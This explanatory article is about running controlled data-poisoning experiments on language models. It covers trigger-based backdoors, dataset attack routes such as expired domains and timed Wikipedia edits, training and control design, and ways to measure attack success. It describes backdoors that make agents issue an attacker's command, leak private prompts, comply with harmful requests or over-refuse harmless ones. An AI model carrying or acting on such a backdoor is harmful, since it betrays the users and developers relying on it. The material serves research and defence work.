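# Controlled data-poisoning experiments: measuring trigger effects and the trade-off between stealth and strength

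## What is a data-poisoning experiment, and why run one?

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into a model's training data to change what the model learns. In a data-poisoning experiment, researchers poison their own model with a known number of these examples and measure the result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ordinary text plus a few hundred altered documents. The models wrote gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and wrote normally otherwise.

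Anthropic, which ran that study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published samples from the largest model. The model continued the opening of a research paper with fluent text about drug doses for patients with organ damage, but produced random multilingual nonsense when the same opening ended with the phrase. The team chose gibberish, a modest target, because it is easy to measure and appears in a model that has had only its initial training on web text. A hidden tendency to write insecure code is harder to study because researchers can test for it reliably only after training the model further to write code.

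### The stages of training, and who can reach the data

Developers train a chatbot or agent in several stages, each with different data. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text taken mostly from the public web. The later stages, called post-training, usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran this sequence at a small scale, from pretraining on 100 billion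 tokens of web text to an agent that operates a computer through typed commands.

Pretraining data is the easiest for outsiders to reach, since anyone can publish a web page, but publishing a page doesn't guarantee that it will enter a particular dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to guarantee this. The first exploits the fact that some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users receive from it. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets. The other uses Wikipedia. Its editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshots used in training sets are taken on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time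 a bad edit to be live when the snapshot is taken, and later reverting the edit doesn't remove it from that snapshot. The team warned the maintainers before publishing, and six of the ten datasets in the study adopted the integrity checks it recommended. The $60 figure predates those changes.

Researchers disagree about how exposed the later stages of training are. Hu and colleagues assume that developers curate their post-training data privately and that it is safe. Souly and colleagues are less sure, because developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors and an attacker could be among them, though they concede that few people have studied how practical this would be. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat post-training as a supply chain in which poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make a coding agent act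 against its user. These researchers may have different developers in mind. A large laboratory that commissions its own examples is less exposed to poisoned public data than a small company that downloads both the model and the data.

Preference data can be tampered with in the same way, and researchers had planted backdoors through it by 2023. Reinforcement learning has no example answers to corrupt, so an attacker would have to tamper with the tasks or the scoring. An employee with access could do any of this. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, argued that one member of a data-collection team could add a few dozen poisoned examples without anyone noticing.

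### Backdoor, trigger, count and rate

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns to show only when its input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, string or other feature. The target behaviour is what the poisoned model is meant to do when the trigger is present, such as switch language or produce gibberish.

The term "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means hidden code that, for example, lets an intruder in with a secret password. Microsoft (2026) describes a model backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. That instruction is stored in the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in code, so software that scans files for malicious code has nothing to match.

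Some triggers are strings so rare that no ordinary user would type them, while others are everyday text. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used the names of a film and a phone. Hu and colleagues used both a rare string and ordinary file paths that contain a company's name. An attacker who uses a rare string must place it where the model will read it, for instance on a web page that an agent visits, whereas the victim supplies an everyday trigger.

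Researchers report the amount of poison as a count or a rate. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents. The poison rate is the poisoned data's share of all the training data, measured by examples or by tokens, which can give quite different figures for the same dataset. The rate alone also doesn't show how much work the attacker has to do. One per cent of a set of 10,000 film reviews is 100 reviews, which one person could write in a few days, whereas a tenth of a per cent of the corpus that Hu and colleagues used is 100 million tokens. Earlier pretraining studies generally fixed the rate, on the assumption that bigger models need proportionally more poison, but Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried.

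"Poisoning" can refer to two kinds of attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the attacker alters only the data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over the finished model. A model-poisoning attacker can do far more, such as rewriting the training objective, so a success rate from that setting may not hold for someone who can only add text.

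### Attacks that need no trigger

Some attackers want to make a model worse overall rather than plant a hidden trigger. Most poisoning research before 2017 studied attacks of this kind, and Chen and colleagues note that these often assumed the attacker controlled a large part of the training set, a fifth of it in some cases. The activists in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* similarly want to make the chatbots useless to everybody.

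A subtler poisoning attack shifts a model's answers on one subject for everyone who asks about it. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, meaning that the attacker doesn't change the user's input. The distinction between this and an ordinary backdoor is not always clear. Suppose a company uses a poisoned model to sort tweets about a phone into favourable and unfavourable ones, and the phone's name is the trigger. Nobody has to insert the trigger, and the model labels every tweet that names the phone as favourable. One could call that a backdoor with a common trigger or a bias about the phone.

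Whether the poison's effect depends on a trigger determines which comparisons researchers can make. With a trigger, they can run the same model on the same prompt twice, once with the trigger and once without. If the poison changes the model's behavior without a trigger, they have to compare the poisoned model with another model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data.

### From stop signs to text

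Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with handwritten digits, where a single bright pixel in one corner was enough to act as a trigger, and then moved on to American traffic signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs, to the training set. The trained network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the sticker, its average accuracy on normal signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned pictures. The team then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

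The attacker in that study was a firm hired to train the network, and it could change any part of the process. Four months later, Chen and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor its training data and could only add a few examples. The target was a face-recognition system, and the trigger was a pair of glasses meant to make anyone wearing them pass for a person the attacker chose. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%.

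Dai and Chen (2019) then applied the method to text in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*. (An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time.) They took negative film reviews, inserted the same harmless sentence at a random place in each, and relabelled them as positive. With 1% of the training reviews poisoned, adding the sentence to negative reviews made the model classify about 95% of them as positive, while its accuracy on normal reviews stayed within two percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data. Wallace and colleagues extended the method from classifiers to models that write and translate.

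A backdoor in a classifier can only make it return a wrong label, but a backdoor in a language model can change the model's tone or make it comply with a request it would normally refuse. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained could run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Terms developed for image labels don't describe open-ended text well, which is partly why Fendley and colleagues wrote their review.

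### Why the question needs an experiment

An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and the amount of poisoned data. They can also train a second model on the same data without the poison, and attribute any difference between the two models, beyond the normal variation between training runs, to the poison.

The traffic-sign experiment shows why the second model is worth training. Gu and colleagues also trained a network to misread any sign with the yellow square, and its accuracy on those signs was 1.3%. But the network trained without poisoned data did worse on them too, with average accuracy falling from 90.0% on normal signs to 82.0%. The sticker alone therefore lowered accuracy by eight points, and a researcher with only the poisoned network could not have separated this from the effect of the poisoning.

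Hu and colleagues tested poisoned and clean models on prompts with and without the trigger. The poisoned agents produced the attacker's command on triggered prompts, at rates that varied widely with the trigger and the size of the model. On the same tasks without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Clean models never produced it, with or without the trigger, which rules out the explanation that agents of this kind sometimes issue such a command anyway.

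A person who downloads a model of unknown history can do almost none of this. They do not know the trigger, and the number of phrases it could be is practically unlimited. They cannot train a clean version for comparison because they do not know which data to leave out. Standard tests of ability will not help much either. Before post-training, the largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on a set of common benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. If the downloaded model later misbehaves, the cause could just as easily be an accidental fault.

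Detection tools narrow this gap somewhat. Microsoft built a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. It relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to repeat pieces of their poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way. However, it needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Developing the scanner also required controlled poisoning. Microsoft's researchers tested it on open models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors they had planted. They could count its misses and false alarms only because they knew which models had backdoors.

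These experiments make the large assumption that the attacker can already modify the training set. Carlini and colleagues complained in 2023 that a vast literature relies on this assumption, though they knew of no real attack at the time that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. A 90% success rate in the laboratory therefore measures how often an attack works once the poisoned data is in the training set, not how likely an attacker is to get it there.

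### Strength and stealth

Researchers studying a poisoning attack mostly want to know its strength and stealth. Strength is how reliably the target behaviour appears when the trigger is present. Stealth is how hard the poison is to notice in the data, in the model's ordinary behaviour or in an audit of the trained model.

An attacker needs both stealth and strength. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the customer tests the backdoored model on a private set of images and rejects it if its accuracy is below a minimum, *a*\*, however well its trigger works. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker also has reason to hide the poisoned examples, because a reviewer who spots them can delete them and a stranger who works out the trigger can use it. Fendley and colleagues found that papers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for attacks that use very little poison.

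Hiding the poison can weaken it. When Wallace and colleagues added 50 poisoned reviews containing a film's title to a sentiment model's training data, the model misclassified every negative test sentence that mentioned the film. When the 50 reviews shared no words with the title, so that searching for it would not find them, the model misclassified 49% of those sentences. Hu and colleagues found the opposite with agents. In most configurations, poison written as ordinary technical prose worked better than poison laid out as conspicuous chat transcripts.

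## How is a controlled poisoning run set up?

The film-review experiment and Hu and colleagues' agent experiment gave different results on how much hiding poison weakens its effect. They also assumed different attackers, planted different behaviours and trained very different models, and any of these differences could explain why the results differ. A researcher has to choose the attacker, the behaviour and the model before training starts, beginning with the attacker.

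### The attacker, the behaviour and the poisoned examples

The threat model specifies what the attacker can and cannot do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who can add any documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of its tokens. The attacker does not know the model's design and cannot control when the documents appear in training or how the model is trained later. The team therefore placed the poison at random positions. They also wrote the poisoned chats in five public chat templates (the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's) and avoided the template their models would learn later, since the attacker could not have known it.

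The next step is to choose a target behaviour. Pretraining experiments need one that can be measured before post-training, so compliance with harmful requests is a poor choice because a freshly pretrained model complies anyway. Besides gibberish, Souly and colleagues therefore used an unprompted switch from English to German, which is abnormal at every stage of training.

They argue that the language switch is the better general test. A program can check it objectively, and a more capable model doesn't score higher just for being more capable, as can happen when a judge rates how harmful an answer is. The switch also resembles a real attack more closely, because the model has to keep writing sensibly while changing only the language, whereas with gibberish its output collapses.

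Stand-ins like these are also safe to publish, but they may be easier to plant than the behaviour they stand for. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the gibberish backdoor survived safety training, while a jailbreak backdoor with the same poison budget had no measurable effect on safety after that training.

Researchers keep the link between trigger and behaviour fixed across the poisoned examples and vary everything else, so that the model learns the link rather than one particular sentence. For example, Hu and colleagues had a language model write documents on 10,000 technical topics in dozens of styles. Mistakes in the poisoned set make the true number of poisoned examples uncertain. Before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, Souly and colleagues checked the language of every question and answer.

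### Adding poison or replacing clean data

If an experiment starts with 1,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, adding the poisoned examples to the clean ones gives a training set of 1,050 and a poison rate of 4.8%. Using them to replace 50 clean examples gives a set of 1,000, of which 950 are clean, and a poison rate of 5%.

When poisoned examples replace clean ones, the model sees poisoned data and also loses clean data. If it then does worse on ordinary inputs, either change could be the reason. Losing 50 clean examples hardly matters, but losing 500 takes away half of the model's normal training data.

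Addition avoids this but makes training longer. If the model updates its weights after every batch of 10 examples, 1,050 examples take 105 updates instead of 100. To account for this, experimenters can train another comparison model on the same 1,000 clean examples plus 50 extra clean ones. It gets as many updates as the poisoned model and differs from it only in the content of the extra 50 examples.

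Researchers either add poison to the clean data or replace some of the clean data with it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes runs that kept every clean document and inserted poison into the stream, with the rate set by tokens. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo language switch, Souly and colleagues drew a fixed number of question-and-answer pairs and replaced some of them with poisoned versions. The choice makes little practical difference in a pretraining corpus of billions of tokens, because a few hundred documents are a tiny share of the data.

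In a small fine-tuning set, adding poisoned examples can substantially change the rest of the data. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, they paired each poisoned example with a harmful request that the model refuses. In a set of 1,000 examples, going from 50 to 100 poisoned examples therefore doubles the refusals and cuts the harmless instructions from 900 to 800. They repeated the experiment with up to 100 times as much data, where the same increase barely reduces the share of harmless instructions.

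### Four ways to train the model

Pretraining from scratch comes closest to a real attack on a developer's web data, and it provides evidence about whether a model can pick up a backdoor while it is still learning language. It is also by far the most expensive option. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models this way in their main experiment. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their experiments used about 175 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations), or roughly 450,000 hours on one A100 chip at the efficiency they report. Even so, each of their models saw only about 5% of the data in a full training run of OLMo, the open model family they were copying.

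Resuming pretraining from a saved checkpoint takes less compute than training from scratch. Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open family of models whose makers saved the weights and the internal state of the training algorithm at many points, so that anyone can continue a run almost exactly as it went. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training and trained it for 100 to 300 more steps, at most about 0.2% of the full run's 143,000. Because these runs were so short, they could try many mixtures of clean and poisoned data. The drawback is that the poison arrives in a short burst, whereas an attacker's web pages would be spread thinly over the whole run.

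Fine-tuning a finished model takes even less compute, so Souly and colleagues could run each setting five times. It also allows experiments that pretraining does not. For example, Llama already refuses harmful requests, so a backdoor that removes the refusal is immediately visible. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, but couldn't see how the training worked. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the harmful behaviour, and they couldn't tell whether this was due to the training method, the learning rate (the size of each update) or the size of the model.

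Training a small adapter is the option that takes the least compute. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the researcher freezes the model's weights and trains a correction to them. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a narrow side of 16, *B* and *A* together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Because training takes so little compute, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) could vary the number of poisoned examples, their share of the dataset and the dataset's size in its LoRA experiments, with up to 400,000 clean examples in a run.

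Some researchers have used LoRA on finished models as a substitute for poisoned pretraining. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this works, because they expect a model trained from scratch to behave quite differently from one that was already trained before it saw the poison. Souly and colleagues raise a related concern about their GPT-3.5 results. They say OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely trains only a small number of weights, which may be why further training weakened the backdoor so easily.

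### Comparison models and test prompts

The unpoisoned control has to go through the same training as the poisoned model, because fine-tuning alone can change a model's scores. Souly and colleagues tested three models on 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test. The original Llama answered 95% correctly, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned without poison on the same number of examples 50%. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original would have made the poison seem responsible for the 20-point drop. Fine-tuning caused the drop, partly because the new data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models got worse at answering with a single letter. The poisoned model scored higher than the fine-tuned control, possibly because its training data was more varied.

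That comparison involved one poisoned model and one control, so it can't show how much the scores would change if the team trained both again. Repeating a run with different random seeds, which change things like the starting weights and the order of the data, gives a rough estimate of this variation. Souly and colleagues used three seeds for every model they pretrained from scratch. For the GPT-3.5 language switch, they usually ran each setting twice, but with 1,000 training examples they added a third run at 30 to 60 poisoned examples, where results varied most. Hu and colleagues trained most of their poisoned models with three seeds but each unpoisoned one only once. None of the unpoisoned agents ever produced the attacker's command, so single runs are enough to show that clean agents don't produce it, but they make small differences in ability harder to interpret.

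The test prompts must be new to the model, or a high score may only mean that it memorised the poison. Hu and colleagues wrote roughly 1,000 test prompts for each trigger, on topics that did not appear in the poisoned documents. For the file-path trigger, they also used paths that were not in those documents.

They also checked whether their rare-string trigger or the text around it set off the behaviour. In the trigger tests, the string sat inside a short block of extra text, such as a log excerpt, attached to an ordinary task. They ran the same tasks with the same block, but replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier.

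### Variables that move together

Even with good controls, it is difficult to change one property of the training data without changing others. Let *P* be the number of poisoned examples, *C* the number of clean ones and *B* the batch size. If the model reads everything once, then

- the poison rate is *P* / (*P* + *C*)
- the number of training steps is (*P* + *C*) / *B*
- the average density, meaning poisoned examples per batch, is *P* × *B* / (*P* + *C*).

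With 50 poisoned examples, 950 clean ones and batches of 10, the poisoning rate is 5%, training takes 100 steps and each batch contains an average of 0.5 poisoned examples. Adding 1,000 clean examples keeps the count of poisoned examples at 50, but it halves both the rate and the average number per batch, and doubles the number of steps. If the backdoor works equally well in both runs, that is evidence that the count matters more than the rate, but the other changes may have cancelled each other out.

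Density, the average number of poisoned examples per batch, matters most when it falls below one, because some updates then include no poison. The largest datasets in *Homeopathic Learning* had 1,500 poisoned examples among 400,000 clean ones, an average of 0.48 per batch.

One way to separate these variables is to distribute the poison unevenly across batches. In their Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues chose both the proportion of poison in each poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared. With batches of 1,024 text sequences, they could poison 10% of every batch or 50% of every fifth batch. Either way, the model sees 512 poisoned sequences in five steps, spread over five updates or concentrated in one. Any difference between the runs therefore comes from how the poison is distributed across batches.

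The effect of when a model sees the poison is harder to isolate. Much more clean training follows early poison than late poison, and developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with a declining learning rate, poison at the very end did little because the updates were tiny by then. With a constant rate, late poison worked well if there was enough of it. A researcher who tried only the declining rate might have concluded that models are hard to poison late in training. To keep the learning rate from confusing the results in the Pythia experiments, the team used the same rate to poison three checkpoints, from early, middle and late in the run.

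### Ten experiments in one run

Pretraining is so expensive that few groups can afford a separate run for each question. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) combined ten experiments in one run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the data. Some experiments inserted invented facts, maths problems or answers to benchmark questions. Others studied memorisation and forgetting, and one planted backdoors. The run took 15 days on eight H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours.

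The original OLMo-2-1B was an unusually close control because it had started from the same weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, apart from the altered text. But it had trained for much longer, so Bordt and Pawelczyk took its checkpoint from step 90,000 and finished both models the same way, lowering the learning rate to zero over 10,000 steps. On benchmark questions that the experiments did not involve, the new model scored 55.15% and the control 55.51%.

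Bordt and Pawelczyk used Zhang and colleagues' code to build two backdoors with different triggers. One took up 0.1% of the training data and made the model repeat its prompt, which an attacker could use to steal private instructions. The other took up 0.01% and made the model produce gibberish. The triggers clearly affected the poisoned model but not the control, and without a trigger the two models behaved much alike. The prompt-repeating backdoor also worked in a version of the model with only 179 million parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk call this a conceptual replication because they confirmed the earlier findings on a newer kind of model without trying to match the exact figures.

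Experiments can validly share a run only if they don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this to mean that an experiment's outcome has the same distribution whether the experiment runs alone or alongside any combination of the others. Ten experiments have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train, so the researchers devised a check that takes less compute.

They took a saved checkpoint of the original model and trained it for 100 steps, with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the text. Then they measured the outcomes of all the experiments, not just that one. They repeated this for each experiment to build a table of how each one affected the others, and added a final row from training on all the data together. To see how much the measurements drift by chance, they trained a checkpoint for 2,000 steps with no intervention and took a reading every 100 steps.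 They counted a change only if it exceeded the full range of those readings.

The check detects interference where one would expect it. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised scores on its harder companion test, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 percentage points. Bordt and Pawelczyk found no interference among the experiments themselves, and the result was the same with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

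The check left out one of the ten experiments, because that experiment removed certain passages from the entire training run and 100 steps cannot reproduce that. The check could also miss an interaction that builds up slowly over 100,000 steps. It used only the prompt-repeating data, so it did not test whether the two backdoors affected each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours, which is a reason to test backdoors against each other before planting several in one run.

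### Gaperon, a set of models with known backdoors

Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, so that researchers could study when such attacks work and test detection tools on them. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gaperon*, at a scale few academic groups can reach. Their team at Inria, the French computing research institute, trained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens.

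The researchers planted two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One was meant to make a model reading English continue in French, and the other in German. For each trigger, they scattered 25,600 poisoned samples through the pretraining data so that each sample appeared once in training. They then took 1,000 documents from a collection of web text newer than the one used in training and measured how often the trigger made the models switch languages.

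| Model size | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The backdoors clearly worked, even though the poison was a tiny part of the training data. However, Gaperon is a weaker controlled experiment than the Bordt and Pawelczyk run. All the models contain the poison, so there is no otherwise identical clean model to compare them with, and the published rates cover only text with a trigger. The rise from 90% to 99% cannot be attributed to model size alone, because the largest model also trained on the least text. The models are more useful as test material, because anyone building a detector can download one that is known to have a harmless backdoor.

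### Containment and release

A model that switches into German needs little containment beyond a clear label on the download page, but an agent that has learned to run an attacker's command needs more.

Researchers can measure such a backdoor without running the command. Hu and colleagues counted a success whenever the agent's output contained the command, and had a separate model judge whether the commands would have worked as written. But the last stage of their pipeline was reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, where a program normally executes what the agent types, so a poisoned agent might issue the planted command before anyone tests it. Researchers therefore have to isolate the agent as soon as it has a working terminal. A sensible setup is a disposable virtual machine with no internet connection and no real passwords or keys, and a planted web address that leads nowhere, so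 that they can log attempts without suffering the consequences.

Researchers differ on what to publish. Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data to avoid helping attackers. They published their findings because the attacks were already in the literature, and because an attacker must commit to the poison first, while a defender who knows of the threat can inspect the data and model afterwards. Zhang and colleagues planned to release code for all four of their attacks, along with 105 model checkpoints. Hu and colleagues released their code, although their backdoor is the most dangerous of the three.

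Researchers do not always keep the more dangerous experiment private. Withholding code probably does little to stop a capable attacker when the paper describes the method, and it makes independent checks harder. Bordt and Pawelczyk had Zhang and colleagues' original code, so they could rebuild the poison in a different model.

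## How is the effect of a trigger measured?

Two teams can plant the same backdoor and report very different success rates, because the rate depends on what counts as a success, how many attempts each prompt gets and what the team compares the result with. Success is simplest to measure when a program can recognise the behaviour, such as a switch from English to German.

### Three rates

Souly and colleagues scored their language-switch backdoor with three rates:

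- attack success rate (ASR) = triggered outputs that show the target behaviour / all triggered outputs
- clean accuracy = normal outputs to prompts without the trigger / all outputs to prompts without the trigger
- near-trigger accuracy = normal outputs to prompts with a similar but wrong trigger / all outputs to such prompts.

An attacker wants all three to be 100%. Near-trigger accuracy is a stricter test of precision than clean accuracy, because a model that switches to German after any odd-looking phrase would pass a test on ordinary prompts but fail one on near-triggers.

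The team used the same rates for the backdoor that made Llama comply with harmful requests. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, had an ASR of 96%, a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. About 7% of near-trigger prompts therefore also set off the backdoor, so a defender who doesn't know the exact trigger has some chance of finding the backdoor with a similar phrase.

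For an image classifier, clean accuracy usually means the share of correct labels. Here it means only the share of trigger-free prompts on which the target behaviour doesn't appear, so a model that answered every question wrongly in English would still score 100% on the language-switch test. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model was supposed to refuse harmful requests, and it refused all of them. But it also refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, compared with 6% for the original Llama and 29% for a model fine-tuned without poison. Some of the perfect clean accuracy may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, and researchers need separate tests of ability and over-refusal to find out.

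### Four cells

A trigger can change the behaviour of a clean model too, as the yellow square did with the traffic signs, so an ASR of 90% isn't necessarily the effect of the backdoor. Working out that effect takes results from a poisoned and a clean model, each with and without the trigger. In this example, with invented numbers, the target behaviour is answering in German:

| Invented numbers | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
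|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 90% | 4% | 86 points |
| Clean model | 12% | 1% | 11 points |

The clean model answers in German 12% of the time when the trigger is present, perhaps because the trigger looks foreign. The effect of the backdoor is the difference between the two differences:

(90 − 4) − (12 − 1) = 75 points.

Of the 90 percentage points, 1 would appear in any model, the trigger alone adds 11, the poison alone adds 3, and 75 appear only when poison and trigger are combined. The poisoned model's clean accuracy is 96%, compared with 99% for the clean model.

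When the other three cells are close to zero, as they were for Hu and colleagues' agents, the ASR and the effect are almost equal. When they aren't, subtraction is less informative. If the trigger alone made the clean model answer in German 60% of the time, even a perfect backdoor could add only about 40 points, so a small effect might just mean there was little room for a larger one.

Using the same prompts in all four cells helps because some prompts elicit the target behaviour more often than others. With a different set in each cell, differences between the prompts would affect the comparison.

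A clean model given the trigger is sometimes too weak a baseline. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor makes a model repeat its private prompt, but people can often get a clean model to reveal its prompt by asking in the right way. The team therefore compared the poisoned models with clean models under a handcrafted extraction attack, to measure what an attacker gains from poisoning over an attack that needs no access to the training data. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the handcrafted attack in the smallest model, which had 604 million parameters, and more in larger models.

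### Gibberish

No program can decide with certainty whether text is gibberish, so researchers use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. If the scoring model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*).

If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1% per token.

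Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level. In the successful runs, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues instead used another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to measure the perplexity of each response, counted those with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish, and reported the share of gibberish responses.

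These thresholds can give different results. Suppose that normal responses have a perplexity of 20, and that the trigger turns 5% of them into noise with a perplexity of 1,020. The average perplexity rises from 20 to 70, just reaching the threshold for a rise, although the backdoor fails 95% of the time. Now suppose that the trigger instead raises 60% of the responses to 90. The average rises by only 42 and no response passes 100, so the attack succeeds by neither measure, even though most responses have become worse. Reporting the full distribution of perplexities, or at least both the average and the share of responses above a threshold, avoids much of this problem.

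High perplexity also doesn't always mean gibberish. A list of unusual names or a passage in a language the scoring model handles poorly can score high. Conversely, meaningless text can score low if it repeats itself, because a phrase that has already appeared ten times is easy to predict. One of Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models answered a triggered request by repeating the same meaningless title, and such text could well score as more predictable than ordinary prose. The scores also depend on the scoring model, so a threshold of 100 under one model may correspond to a different figure under another.

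### Leaked prompts

For the prompt-repeating backdoor, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt appeared in the output. They used the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

leakage = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the prompt.

Suppose the private prompt is "never reveal the code 4921 to anyone" and the model answers "I will never give the code to anyone". If each word is one token, the longest common subsequence is "never the code to anyone", which is five of the prompt's seven tokens. The leakage score is therefore 71%, even though the answer doesn't contain the code. A French translation of the full prompt would reveal everything but score close to zero. Long answers also tend to score higher by chance, because they contain more common words that match the prompt in order.

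Because an attacker can ask repeatedly, the team also took the highest leakage among 10 outputs for each prompt. That maximum rises with the number of outputs even in a clean model, so the comparison is fair only if both models get the same number of attempts. When Zhang and colleagues gave both models repeated attempts, leakage rose faster with the backdoor than with the handcrafted attack.

### Harmful answers and commands

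Researchers usually use another model to check whether an answer complies with a harmful request. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each answer as compliance or refusal, while Zhang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

A judge model makes two kinds of error. Let *s* be the share of real successes that it recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is

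*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%, a true rate of 60% with the trigger is measured as 56%, and a true rate of 2% without it as 6.7%. The measured difference is about 49 points instead of 58. In general, the judge shrinks the difference between two cells by a factor of *s* − *f*, here 0.85. Researchers can estimate *s* and *f* by labelling a sample of the outputs by hand, then correct for the error.

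This correction assumes that the judge is equally reliable in every cell, which may not hold when the trigger changes the style of the output. When Zhang and colleagues tested their jailbreak backdoor, the judge's labels showed no consistent rise in unsafe answers. But the researchers saw that the trigger had drastically changed the models' behaviour, often making the output incoherent. It was probably correct not to label incoherent text as harmful, but those labels don't show that the trigger had no effect.

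Hu and colleagues used a judge only to check a random sample of the outputs in which a program had found the attacker's command. The judge rated 98.5% of the commands triggered by the file path, and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string, as able to run as written. This shows that the program rarely counted a broken command as a success. The check didn't measure how many working variants the program missed, because it covered only outputs that the program had already matched.

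### One attempt or thirty-two

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can set off a backdoor on one attempt and not on the next. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@*k* is the share of prompts on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If prompt *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of success on each attempt, then

- Pass@1 = the average of *p*ᵢ over all prompts
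- Pass@*k* = the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over all prompts.

Suppose every prompt has an 8% chance of success per attempt. The chance that all 32 attempts fail is 0.92³², or about 7%, so Pass@32 is about 93%. Now suppose half the prompts have a 16% chance and the other half have none. Pass@1 is still 8%, but Pass@32 is only about 50%, because half the prompts never succeed. For a given Pass@1, Pass@*k* is highest when every prompt has the same chance of success.

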